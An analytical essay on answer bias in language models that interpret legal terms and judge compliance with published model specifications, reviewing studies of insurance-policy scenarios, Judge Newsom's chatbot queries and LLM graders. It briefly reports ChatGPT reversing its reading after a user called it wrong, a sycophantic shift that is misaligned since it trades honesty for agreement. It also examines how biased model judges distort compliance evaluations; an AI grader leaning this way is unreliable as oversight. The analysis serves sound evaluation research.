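*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article optimistic about such uses of models, cites work by Kruse as evidence that models can reproduce ordinary judgments quite accurately. But even if a model closely matched Tobia's survey on every object, the cause of the match would remain uncertain. The model might interpret "vehicle" as people do, or it might interpret the word more narrowly and have a yes-bias that offsets the difference. Its training text may also have included Tobia's results.

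### Nine ways to ask about one insurance claim

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how the form of the question affects models' answers. It used 138 scenarios from *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues, 2023), a study of human readers. Each scenario pairs a provision from an insurance policy with a loss. In one, Steve's policy covers damage to his car and its accessories, and a minor accident damages his GPS. Whether the insurer has to pay depends on whether the GPS is an "accessory". On average, about 30 people had judged each scenario, choosing between "yes", "no" and "can't decide", and the majority favored coverage in 84 of the 138.

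The 15 models were eight versions of Meta's Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion parameters), five smaller models from the OLMo, Mistral and Gemma families, and OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. Purushothama and colleagues took each verdict from the first-token probabilities, adding up those for different capitalizations of "yes" and of "no". They also checked the written answers of the largest Llama base model by hand, and the two methods agreed about 97 percent of the time.

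When asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", six models each gave the same answer for at least 127 of the 138 scenarios. Purushothama and colleagues compare these models to stopped clocks. Both versions of Llama 1B answered "yes" every time, while the instruction-tuned Llama 8B answered "no" every time, so the direction of the bias again varied within one model family. GPT-4 was much closer to people, judging the policyholder covered in 77 scenarios where people did so in 84.

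A model that always answers "yes" to one question may be biased toward the word "yes" or toward the verdict "covered". The other eight wordings help distinguish the two. The table below gives all nine in shortened form, using the trampoline case, in which John is the contractor. The last column shows how often each wording produced a minority verdict across 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. A minority verdict is one that differs from the verdict the same model gave to most of the nine wordings.

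| Question | What "yes" or "A" means | Minority verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Covered | 188 |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Covered | 275 |
| Is John not covered? | Not covered | 489 |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Covered | 501 |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | Not covered | 1,045 |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | Not covered | 1,256 |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Covered | 918 |
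| A. John is covered. B. John is not covered. | Covered | 809 |
| A. John is not covered. B. John is covered. | Not covered | 493 |

A model gave the same verdict across all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations. Five of these came from GPT-4, three from the instruction-tuned Llama 8B and one from Ministral 8B, a Mistral model.

This result is less bad than it sounds, because a single failure breaks unanimity and several wordings test more than answer bias. Three of the questions contain "not", one of which also asks whether the model disagrees, and a fourth asks about disagreement without "not". The question that combines the two is a double negative, which is hard even for people. On that question, GPT-4's probabilities moved furthest from its plain answers, and its verdicts tended to be the opposite of people's. It seems to have answered the reverse of the question, which is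 an error in handling negation rather than a preference for a word.

Purushothama and colleagues also counted the results without the four wordings that most often produced minority verdicts: the two with "disagree", the negated "agree" question and the first list of options. Models then gave the same verdict under every remaining wording in 699 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, or about a third. GPT-4 did so on 92 of the 138 scenarios.

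Two pairs of wordings mostly avoid the problem with negation, because they differ only in how they arrange the answers. Purushothama and colleagues don't report how often the two wordings in each pair gave different verdicts, but we can calculate limits from the table, because two verdicts differ whenever exactly one of them is in the minority. Reversing "yes or no" changed between 87 and 463 verdicts, or 4 to 22 percent. Swapping the two descriptions while keeping the letters in place changed between 316 and 1,302, or 15 to 63 percent. Lists of options were probably less stable than yes-or-no questions, although we can't tell from the swap whether the position or the letter was responsible.

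In the instruction-tuned Gemma, the effect of the list hardly depended on the scenario. Switching from the plain question to the first list of options changed the model's probabilities by an average of 0.78, on a scale where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means completely different ones. The standard deviation across scenarios was only 0.04.

In the questions that ask for agreement, changing "John is covered" to "John is not covered" also had a large effect, lowering the share of "covered" verdicts from the instruction-tuned Llama 70B by 46 percentage points. In the notation for flip pairs, *b* was about 0.46, a strong lean toward "yes". Braun found that the same model leaned toward "no" on plain yes/no questions, so this is more evidence that asking for agreement moves models toward "yes".

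### What a model would do if it ignored the scenario

We can also use the table of wordings to work out how a model would score if its answers depended only on form. Purushothama and colleagues don't report this result; it is calculated from the published tables. For every scenario, a model that always answered "yes" and "A" would say "covered" for five of the nine wordings and "not covered" for the other four. A model that always answered "no" and "B" would give the reverse verdicts. A model that always answered "yes" and "B", or always chose whichever answer came first, would also split 5 to 4.

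By contrast, a model that understood all nine questions and had a settled reading of the policy would split 9 to 0. This table shows the actual splits for five of the models and for all 15 together. The last row shows the splits expected if a coin toss decided every answer.

| | 5–4 | 6–3 | 7–2 | 8–1 | 9–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | 129 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3B, base | 95 | 40 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
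| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 6 | 39 | 59 | 31 | 3 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 25 | 33 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 9 | 57 | 63 | 5 |
| All 15 models | 643 | 714 | 556 | 148 | 9 |
| Coin tosses (2,070 scenarios) | 1,019 | 679 | 291 | 73 | 8 |

The instruction-tuned Llama 1B behaved almost exactly like a model with fixed answers. It split 5 to 4 on 129 of its 138 scenarios, whereas random answers would produce only about 68 such splits. GPT-4 split 7 to 2 or 8 to 1 on 120 scenarios, so the content of the question evidently influenced it much more.

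Llama 1B's results on the smaller set of five wordings fit always answering "yes" and "B" better than always answering "yes" and "A". The model split the five wordings 4 to 1 on 125 scenarios, as "yes" and "B" would, whereas "yes" and "A" would split them 3 to 2. Other patterns of answers could give the same splits.

Because nine is an odd number, the wordings also can't cancel a bias completely. If we took the majority verdict from a model that always answered "yes" and "A", we would conclude that every policyholder was covered.

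A lopsided split doesn't show that a model read the term sensibly either. The base version of Llama 1B gave the same verdict under all five wordings on 109 of the 138 scenarios, more than GPT-4 did. But it had answered "yes" to the plain question on all 138, so all 109 of those verdicts were "covered". It gave this verdict even when that meant answering "no" to "Is John not covered?" The model appears to be biased toward that verdict, largely regardless of the wording or the facts of the claim.

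### How closely the verdicts match people's

Purushothama and colleagues compared the models' answers with the human judgments to find out whether the answers reflected the scenarios. For each wording, they calculated R², the share of the variation in people's answers that a model's probabilities account for. Only GPT-4 (0.60) and the instruction-tuned Llama 70B (0.52) exceeded 0.5, both on the plain yes/no question. No other model exceeded 0.27 on any wording.

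Purushothama and colleagues then used the human data to choose the best cutoff between "covered" and "not covered" for each model. With its cutoff, GPT-4 matched the human majority on 83 percent of the scenarios, compared with 61 percent for always guessing "covered".

In one scenario that GPT-4 got wrong, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in it. The tub cracks and the paint damages her walls. Her insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17 percent of people thought that the policy covered her, but GPT-4 favored "covered" by 0.85 on a scale from −1 to +1.

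Some of the disagreement between models and people could come from a difference between the questions, so the models may not have misread the policy. Their prompts included an instruction to consider just how ordinary speakers would understand a particular term, which in Belinda's case was "internal source". A bathtub inside a house is plausibly an internal source. People judged whether the policy covered the claim, so they could also object that paint isn't water.

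According to the line that Purushothama and colleagues fitted to GPT-4's results, people favored coverage by about 56 to 44 when GPT-4 was evenly divided. For the instruction-tuned Llama 70B, the split among people was 68 to 32. Both models thus leaned more toward "not covered" than people did, which could reflect either a no-bias or a narrower reading of the policies.

GPT-4 was also more decisive than people. As GPT-4's preference moved from one end of the scale to the other, the fitted share of people who favored coverage rose only from about 30 percent to a little over 80 percent. GPT-3.5 showed the same tendency with "vehicle". *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) similarly reports that, on 25 legal questions about what is reasonable, models often gave less varied answers than people even when their typical answers were close. Repeated answers from a model are therefore a poor substitute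 for answers from different people, whether or not the model has an answer bias.

Martínez draws a more favorable conclusion in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, which uses disputes from real American cases. According to Purushothama and colleagues' summary, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78 percent of the items, and on 83 percent of those with a clear majority view. Martínez found that leading models predicted agreement among people about as well as judges did.

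Purushothama and colleagues consider these figures compatible with their own, but they don't think a judge should accept answers from a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. Matching judges seems a reasonable standard for a second opinion, but not for a tool meant to correct them. Martínez also used ordinary yes/no questions, so the 78 percent doesn't measure how many answers would stay consistent under a reversal.

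### Judge Newsom's questions

Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, has put questions like these to chatbots in two cases. In his May 2024 concurring opinion in *Snell*, he reported asking ChatGPT what "landscaping" ordinarily means and whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT said it could be. Newsom argued that models learn from such a wide range of writing that they can usefully predict how people ordinarily use words.

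In *Deleon*, decided in September 2024, the question was whether someone who keeps a person from moving by threatening them with a gun has "physically restrained" that person. This time Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each, in a new chat each time. The answers tended to emphasize physical force or barriers.

Repeating a question protects against an unusual reply but not against answer bias, because every repetition has the same form. The open question about meaning doesn't offer a "yes" to agree with, but it produces a definition that somebody then has to apply to the case. The trampoline question required a verdict, but it was asked only in the affirmative form.

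Lee and Egbert, in *Artificial Meaning?*, put Newsom's trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times. They sorted the replies into three groups:

- 68 said yes.
- 18 said that it could be landscaping, but not in the traditional sense.
- 14 said that it could be landscaping under certain conditions.

Lee and Egbert present the differences among these replies as evidence of inconsistency, but none of the replies is a plain "no". If ChatGPT had been limited to "yes" or "no", it might have said "yes" all 100 times, which would have hidden the doubt in 32 of the replies. We also can't tell how much of the 68 percent comes from yes-bias, because Lee and Egbert didn't repeat the question in reverse.

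In another test, they told ChatGPT that its answer was wrong and asked the original question again. It now replied that landscaping typically doesn't include installing a trampoline. This is better evidence of sycophancy than of yes-bias, because the user had expressed a view.

In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) wanted to show that subtler changes could have the same effect. They used Ministral 8B with a low temperature and a fixed random seed so that others could reproduce the answers exactly. Its answer to Newsom's trampoline question was that the installation could count as landscaping, although "hardscaping" was more accurate. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", its answer was that the installation was not typically landscaping.

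The extra sentence isn't entirely neutral, although Waldon and colleagues call it that. It prompts the model to think of an alternative name if the answer is "no" and offers nothing comparable if the answer is "yes". A closer test of answer bias would omit that sentence and ask whether the installation is "landscaping" and whether it is "something other than landscaping".

For "physically restrained", they asked what kinds of meanings people associate with the phrase in ordinary English. The model listed six, including a feeling of being held back emotionally or psychologically, while its answer to Newsom's original question had mentioned only physical force or means. But a question about kinds of meanings presupposes that there are several, so a longer and looser list is a reasonable response.

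These examples show that a small, seemingly harmless change can reverse a model's judgment, but not how often this happens, because Waldon and colleagues searched for wordings that would change the answer and report only one reply to each. They present the exercise as a demonstration and acknowledge that larger models may be harder to manipulate.

### Two thousand paraphrases of each dispute

Jonathan Choi (2025), in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, tested many more wordings. He had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes taken from Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, law professors who favor using language models to interpret contracts. He then measured how the relative probability of the two possible answers varied. It varied considerably, across different models, training methods and ways of processing the output. Grimmelmann, Sobel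 and Stein (2026) also criticize Arbel and Hoffman's method in *Generative Misinterpretation*. According to Waldon and colleagues, the three found that the method's results depend heavily on minor choices in how it is carried out.

*Generative Gap Filling* objects that Choi reports how widely the probabilities spread but not how often the verdict changes, which is what matters to the parties in a case. The objection is fair, because all the paraphrases favor the same verdict if the probability of "covered" ranges from 0.60 to 0.95, while a range of only 0.45 to 0.55 can split them evenly. Purushothama and colleagues did count verdicts and found many reversals, but mostly in weaker models than a judge would be likely to use.

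Claude's paraphrases also sometimes changed the wording substantially, so part of the variation may come from differences in content. Paraphrasing doesn't necessarily remove a bias, because if "yes" stands for the same verdict in all 2,000 versions, their average will still include the model's lean toward "yes".

### Evidence from newer models

Purushothama and colleagues chose mostly base models and models with only limited further training, to test Newsom's argument that training on a vast amount of text is enough to make a model a good guide to ordinary meaning. GPT-4 was the only model they included that had extensive training on people's preferences, and they included no reasoning models. They acknowledge that their results may underestimate what newer models can do.

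*Sense and sensitivity* (Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, 2026) followed up by testing GPT-5 on fewer wordings and comparing its answers with new human judgments of similar scenarios. With reasoning, GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes in wording, which fits Huang's finding that reasoning greatly reduced the largest biases. But its answers still didn't correlate well with people's. Making a model's answers more consistent therefore doesn't necessarily bring its reading of a term closer to that of ordinary speakers.

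The newest model in these tests of wording on real terms is GPT-5, from 2025. Huang and Hasan and colleagues tested models from 2026, but on moral dilemmas and logical inferences. The same model can lean in different directions on different kinds of questions, so those results don't show how a 2026 model would lean on "landscaping" or "accessory".

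## How answer bias becomes a false reading of a specification

Most people who ask a model which cases a specification covers ask about each case once, always in the same form, and count the answers. The formulas for flip pairs show how much that count can differ from the model's actual reading.

### How far a count can move

Solving z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋ for the two probabilities that the model judges a case covered gives

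"Is it covered?": p₊ = (1 + z + b)/2

"Is it outside?": p₋ = (1 + z − b)/2

An unbiased model would judge the case covered with probability (1 + z)/2 whichever question it was asked. Asking only "Is it covered?" therefore adds b/2 to the estimate, and asking only "Is it outside?" subtracts b/2.

Clear cases add nothing to this error. Since a probability must lie between 0 and 1, the size of b can't exceed 1 − |z|. This limit is 0 when the model always judges that the term covers the case (z = 1) or always judges that it doesn't (z = −1).

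The table shows this for an invented specification with 100 cases and a model with a yes-bias on the borderline ones. The last two columns give the expected number of cases the model judges covered if it is sampled once per case.

| Cases | Number | z | b | "Is it covered?" | "Is it outside?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly in | 30 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Clearly out | 40 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline | 30 | 0 | 0.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
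| Total | 100 | | | 52.5 | 37.5 |

Without the bias, both totals would be 45. The gap becomes much wider if we record only the model's most likely answer. Under the first question, the model judges each borderline case covered with probability 0.75, so all 30 count as covered and the total is 60. Under the second question, the probability is 0.25, so none of them count and the total is 30. The model now seems to judge twice as many cases covered under the first question, though its reading is the same under both.

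Even a small bias can change the most likely answer when a case is an exact tie. If b were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the sampled totals would be 46.5 and 43.5, but the totals for the most likely answer would still be 60 and 30. Real cases are rarely exact ties, but the most likely answer changes with the question whenever b is greater than the absolute value of z.

### Judges that contradict themselves

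In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues looked for this problem in models that apply written criteria. They had 14 models judge 1,000 answers for truthfulness, 1,000 texts for toxicity, 1,000 sentences for grammar, and 300 chatbot responses for whether they gave "actionable, concrete guidance" toward a prohibited goal. Each model judged every item twice, once for the property and once for its opposite ("not truthful", "non-toxic", "grammatically incorrect", or "avoided" such guidance). The models reasoned step by step before answering "Yes" or "No".

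Every model contradicted itself on some items by giving the same word both times. Averaged over the four tasks, this happened on 5.7 percent of items for GPT-5-mini, the most consistent model, and 66 percent for the smallest Llama model.

Hwang and colleagues also report how far each model's share of "yes" answers was from one half. This difference equals b/2. Because b also equals the share of items with two "yes" answers minus the share with two "no" answers, we can work out how many contradictions were of each kind. The figures below weight each task by its number of items, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

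| Judge | Contradictions | "Yes" to both | "No" to both | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.7% | 1.0% | 3.7% | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5% | 1.9% | 3.6% | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.4% | 6.6% | 1.8% | +0.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 58.8% | 11.2% | 47.6% | −0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.4% | 31.9% | 31.5% | 0.00 |

About four fifths of GPT-5's contradictions were two "no" answers, while about four fifths of Llama 3.3's were two "yes" answers. The smallest Llama contradicted itself on most items, but its average b is almost zero because its double "yes" and double "no" answers canceled out. An average b should therefore be reported with the rate of contradictions.

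GPT-5 contradicted itself on 10.7 percent of the items about prohibited guidance and 2.1 percent of those about toxicity. The guidance items may include more borderline cases, because "actionable" and "concrete" are matters of degree. In one example, the prohibited goal was a video game that glorified violence against civilians. GPT-5 judged that the response had provided concrete guidance, because it specified the game's format, missions and weapons. It also judged that the response had avoided concrete guidance, because the description was generic and had no implementation details.

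### Models that apply published specifications

Asking whether a response complies with a rule is also asking whether a term, "compliant response", covers a case. AI companies now publish specifications for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and researchers often use other models to judge whether responses comply with them.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gave three judges the whole Model Spec and had them label each response "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) had judges answer true or false to whether a response adhered to a single statement from OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's guidelines. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) had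 five judges decide whether responses from real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. In OpenAI's own evaluation, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), GPT-5 scores each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

None of the four papers describes reversing the question, or changing the order or names of the answers. The prompt used by Zhang and colleagues asks only whether the response complies, and it always lists "compliant" first. The judges tested by He and colleagues were told to interpret the rules narrowly, broadly or by one of ten other strategies, but those instructions are meant to change how the judges read the rules, not the form of the question. A scale from 1 to 7 has no "yes" to prefer, but a grader can still lean toward one end, and because of the cutoff between 5 and 6, a small lean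 can change the verdict.

The results may still be correct, but we can't tell how much of them comes from answer bias, so we could draw several mistaken conclusions from them.

### Broad and narrow prohibitions

Suppose the invented specification lists things prohibited in a park. When asked "Is this prohibited?" about each of the 100 cases, the yes-biased model classifies an average of 52.5 as prohibited. When asked "Is this allowed?", it answers "yes" too often, so it classifies only 37.5 as prohibited. Someone who used the first question would conclude that the model reads the prohibition broadly, and someone who used the second would conclude that it reads it narrowly. A model with a no-bias would give the opposite impression in each case.

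In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) measured a similar effect with moral dilemmas. They asked 16 models whether they agreed with proposals of the form "They should..." and "They should not...", and counted disagreement with a "should not" proposal as endorsement of the action. By this count, four small open models endorsed the action 24 percent of the time when the proposal used "should" and 77 percent when it used "should not".

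The models' actual answers hardly changed, however. They agreed with 24 percent of the positive proposals and 23 percent of the negative ones. In the notation for flip pairs, z is 0.01 and b is −0.53, so on average these models favored neither side and leaned heavily toward "disagree". *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) reports similar figures and attributes them to models ignoring the word "not". The averages fit that explanation, but they also fit a general lean toward "disagree". A model that ignored "not" would agree with both versions of some proposals and disagree with both versions of others, whereas a general lean would favor "disagree" on all of them.

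Answer bias might also partly explain why each of the five judges that He and colleagues tested favored broad readings of rules on average. They looked at conversations where a judge gave one verdict when told to read a rule broadly and the other when told to read it narrowly. They then checked which verdict the judge gave without either instruction.

Four rules were exceptions. The judges strongly favored broad readings of two requirements, that a response "minimize existential risks for humanity" and that it support life, liberty and personal security. Most judges favored narrow readings of two rules that are wholly or partly bans, one on harming or offending non-Western cultural traditions and one on toxicity, racism, sexism and other harms.

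A bias toward the verdict "complies" would produce this pattern. Reading "support" broadly makes it easier for a response to comply, but reading "harmful" broadly makes it harder, so a judge with this bias would seem to read terms broadly in the first kind of rule and narrowly in the second. The judges may also have been right, since most ordinary responses are harmless. Asking them whether each response violated the rule would help distinguish these explanations.

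### Comparing two drafts

Answer bias can distort a comparison between two drafts of a specification even when the model is asked the same question about both. The bias acts only on unclear cases, and one draft may leave more of them than the other.

Suppose that a second, vaguer draft has 20 cases clearly in, 30 clearly out and 50 borderline. An unbiased model would cover 45 cases under either draft. With the same yes-bias as before, the results are:

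| | First draft | Vaguer draft |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it covered?", sampled | 52.5 | 57.5 |
| "Is it outside?", sampled | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| "Is it covered?", most likely answer | 60 | 70 |
| "Is it outside?", most likely answer | 30 | 20 |

A drafter who asked only "Is it covered?" would conclude that the vaguer wording extends the rule, and might narrow it for no good reason. Asking only "Is it outside?" would suggest that the vaguer wording makes the rule cover less.

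The same problem arises when a grader compares two models. Guo and Wolfe sensibly advise readers to compare models' compliance scores rather than take the absolute figures too seriously. But comparing scores removes the grader's bias only if the models produce about the same number of borderline responses.

He and colleagues compared drafts automatically. They used a model to rewrite five rules so that a judge would give more consistent verdicts under 12 interpretive strategies. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all verdicts agree and 1 when they split evenly. One rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version required it not to "promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

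Three of the five rewritten rules turn a "must" into a "must not" in this way. A response that gives a pancake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so it's debatable whether it complies with the original rule, but it clearly complies with the new one because it doesn't promote torture. The new rule is easier to apply to ordinary conversations because it demands less. Most of the seven people who compared the versions didn't see a substantial change in meaning, but the judges assessed whole conversations, where the difference matters a lot. Comparing compliance rates under the two versions would mix the change in what the rule requires with the change in the number of borderline cases and any effect of the word "not".

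### Agreement between models

Two models that give the same answers may share a bias rather than a reading of the specification. Suppose both have z = 0 and b = 0.5 on the 30 borderline cases. If they answer "Is it covered?" independently, they agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5 percent, of them, compared with 50 percent for two unbiased models. If we record only each model's most likely answer, they agree on all 100 cases, even though neither has a settled reading of the borderline ones.

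Opposite biases can make two models seem to read a specification differently when they read it the same way. If b is 0.5 for one model and −0.5 for the other, their most likely answers differ on all 30 borderline cases, although z is 0 for both.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, point out that looking for disagreement between models will miss a contradiction in a specification if all the models resolve it the same way. Their method has a model search the text for conflicting rules and describe a concrete situation in which no response could satisfy both. It reported 13 conflicts in the Model Spec, and the researchers confirmed five of them. The model may well have been too ready to report a conflict, but a person can check the situations it describes, which a bare "yes" would not allow.

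Zhang and colleagues treat disagreement between judges as a sign that the specification is unclear. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of 5,000 responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, while OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent. Overall agreement among the three models was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

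Claude and o3 disagreed on 32.5 percent of the responses, and we can work out from their flagging rates that Claude alone flagged about 22.5 percent and o3 alone about 10 percent. The split between Claude and Gemini was similarly lopsided, but o3 and Gemini disagreed almost equally in both directions. Zhang and colleagues say that no judge was consistently strict or lenient, which may be true of individual topics, but Claude flagged more responses overall. It may have applied a stricter reading, preferred the label "non-compliant", or chosen "ambiguous" more often.

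The judges' explanations suggest that at least some of this arises because they read the rule differently. One response outlined a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, as the parent had asked. o3 accepted it because it contained no false statements, whereas Claude objected that leaving out established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. Both are recognizable interpretations of a rule about accuracy. But each of GPT-5's explanations in the video game example also sounded reasonable on its own, so a plausible explanation doesn't rule out answer bias.

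Judges can also agree because they share a literal reading. In Ahmed and colleagues' study, three judge models from different companies all rejected responses that explained how to perform CPR. The statement they applied was about preventing imminent harm, but it also required the assistant to give only generic advice and to disclaim expertise. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the rejections to the statement's wording and the judges' narrow focus on it. This seems right, since the judges' objections match specific words in the statement.

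### Stable answers

If we keep asking "Is it covered?" about a borderline case in the example, the share of "covered" answers settles at 75 percent instead of the unbiased 50 percent.

A majority vote makes this worse. If each answer is "covered" with probability 0.75, the majority of five answers is "covered" about 90 percent of the time. The expected total for the specification rises from 52.5 cases to about 57, and with more votes it approaches the 60 we get by taking the most likely answer for each case.

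Guo and Wolfe use the median of five scores from the same grader with the same prompt. This protects against an occasional odd score, but not against a bias that affects all five. Their two other safeguards help more than repetition does. First, each test prompt comes with a short rubric that defines compliance in that situation. For a bot that may reply only with a single haiku, anything else counts as non-compliant, which leaves few borderline cases. Second, they compared the grader's verdicts under these rubrics with human labels on invented responses. This should reveal a strong bias, though responses written to be compliant or non-compliant may be clearer than real ones.

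Ahmed and colleagues used greedy decoding, so each judge always gave its most likely answer. In the example above, this produced the widest gap between the two questions.

A model can answer a repeated question the same way each time and still contradict itself when the question is reversed. Hwang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini three times with identical prompts, and its verdicts differed on only 0.8 percent of items. When they reversed the question, it contradicted itself on 5.7 percent. Elkins and Chun likewise found that removing the randomness from models' answers didn't make the models less sensitive to negation. Anyone who tested these models only by repeating prompts would have greatly overestimated their reliability.

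### When the shift belongs to the meaning

All of this assumes that exactly one of "covered" and "outside" is true of each case. That is disputable for a vague term, since someone who is undecided about an electric scooter may truthfully answer "no" to both questions.

Let c be the probability that a model takes the case to be covered, o the probability that it takes it to be outside, and g the probability that it takes it to be neither, with c + o + g = 1. If the model has no answer bias, it answers "yes" to "Is it covered?" with probability c. It answers "no" to "Is it outside?" with probability 1 − o, which equals c + g. The formula for flip pairs then gives

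b = c − (c + g) = −g

Genuine doubt about the case therefore looks exactly like a no-bias. In the example with 100 cases, suppose that g is 0.5 for each borderline case and that c and o are both 0.25. "Is it covered?" then gives 37.5 cases and "Is it outside?" gives 52.5, the same two figures as before but swapped. Neither figure is a mistake now, because the first is the number of cases the model takes to be covered and the second also includes those it leaves undecided. A model that takes a borderline case to be partly inside and partly outside might answer "yes" to both questions, which would look like a yes-bias.

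The reversed question may also carry its own presupposition. "Is it outside?" can suggest that somebody has already treated the case as inside, and "Is this allowed?" can suggest that permission is needed. In the test on prohibited guidance, saying that a response "avoided" giving guidance might imply that the model deliberately withheld it, rather than simply didn't give any.

Elkins and Chun consider a version of this objection. "They should" and "they should not" aren't complements, because someone who thinks an action is permitted but not required can reject both. But when people classified 198 of the models' answers, only one took this position, so it can't explain much of the shift. The forced choice also distorted the results. Counting disagreement with a prohibition as endorsement overstated real endorsement by 38 percent, because it included permission, refusal and hedging. As with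 Huang's free-text replies, though, the middle position may be more common in membership questions.

We can better distinguish doubt from answer bias by keeping the question fixed and changing only the order or labels of the answers. Whether "yes" or "no" is printed first can't affect what "vehicle" means, so any resulting shift is answer bias. This test doesn't detect verdict attachment, which stays the same when the order and labels change. Clear cases don't help distinguish doubt from answer bias, because the shift should disappear there under either explanation.

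To measure how much of the shift comes from doubt, we can add a third answer, "the specification leaves this open", and rotate its position. If doubt explains the two "no" answers, the model should choose the third answer under both questions, and the remaining "yes" and "no" answers should be consistent. Similarly, when Song and colleagues let models answer "Unanswerable", that option drew more answers away from "no" than from "yes". If the remaining answers still contradict each other, doubt isn't the whole explanation.

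We could also add a clause to the specification: "Anything that this rule does not cover is outside it." A scooter must then be either covered by the rule or outside it, though the clause doesn't settle which. If a model interprets the clause correctly and still answers "no" to both questions, a gap in the meaning can't explain its answers. To check for presuppositions, we would repeat the test with several opposites, such as "falls outside the rule" and "is exempt from the rule". A shift that appears with only one of them probably comes from that wording, while a shift that appears with all of them is more likely to be answer bias.

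Some existing results count against an explanation based purely on meaning. GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 applied the same criteria to the same items, but GPT-5's contradictions were mostly pairs of "no" answers and Llama's were mostly pairs of "yes" answers. The criteria alone can't account for both patterns, although the models might treat borderline cases differently. GPT-5's explanations in the video game example are harder to defend. It described the same response as specific under one question and generic under the other. If it had considered the response partly concrete, it could have given that reason both times.

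## Corrections and their limits

Some corrections estimate the bias and subtract it from the model's scores. Others ask the question in several forms so that opposite biases cancel, or replace the yes/no answer with a rating or free text. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that, with two possible answers, every subtraction method moves the threshold a score must pass to count as positive, and the methods differ only in where they put it.

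### Calibration on an empty input

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known subtraction method, which was developed for GPT-3. The prompts contained a few solved examples, such as one negative and one positive film review, followed by a new review to classify. GPT-3 was biased toward labels that appeared often in the examples or near their end, and toward words that were common in its training text.

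To measure the combined effect, they replaced the new review with "N/A". An unbiased model would have given "Positive" a probability of 50 percent, but GPT-3 gave it 61.8 percent. They then divided each answer's probability by its probability for "N/A" and chose the answer with the larger result. For example, a review with a 60 percent probability of "Positive" would get 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so it would now count as negative.

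Correcting for the bias a model shows on an empty input raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but the result depended on the choice of empty input. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5 percent without the correction, 69.1 percent when the empty input was "the", and 79.4 percent when it was "the man". Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged over three empty inputs in their main experiments.

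More basically, the method can treat a reasonable "no" to a membership question as a bias toward "no". The reasonable answer to "Is N/A a vehicle?" is "no". Suppose an unbiased model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20 on that question and 0.45 for the electric scooter. The correction divides the scooter's 0.45 for "yes" by 0.20 and its 0.55 for "no" by 0.80. After rescaling so the two sum to 1, the scooter's "yes" rises to 0.77. Random words in place of "N/A" wouldn't help much, because most things aren't vehicles either.

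Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, found a similar failure on tasks that compare two texts. When both texts are "N/A", they match, and the model may treat the match as a reason to answer positively. On a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, calibration with "N/A" lowered a small PaLM 2 model's accuracy from 81 to 57 percent but raised a larger PaLM 2 model's accuracy from 65 to 70 percent. A prompt that pairs a clause with a case also compares two texts, so it risks the same failure.

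### Subtracting a standing preference

Bhatt and Ivanova tested two corrections on their balanced sets of yes/no questions. For the one they call Generic, they measured the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" at the start of a text, with no question before them, and subtracted these from the log-probabilities of the same answers to each real question.

The Specific correction uses the questions themselves. They ran the model on 80 percent of a dataset and calculated

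c = (1/2n) × [Σ log p(yes) − Σ log p(no)]

where n is the number of questions in that 80 percent. They then applied c to the remaining 20 percent and rotated the split until every question had received a correction. To remove a yes-bias, we have to subtract c from the score for "yes" and add it to the score for "no". The paper describes the opposite signs, but those would double the average lean, and the reported results show it almost disappearing.

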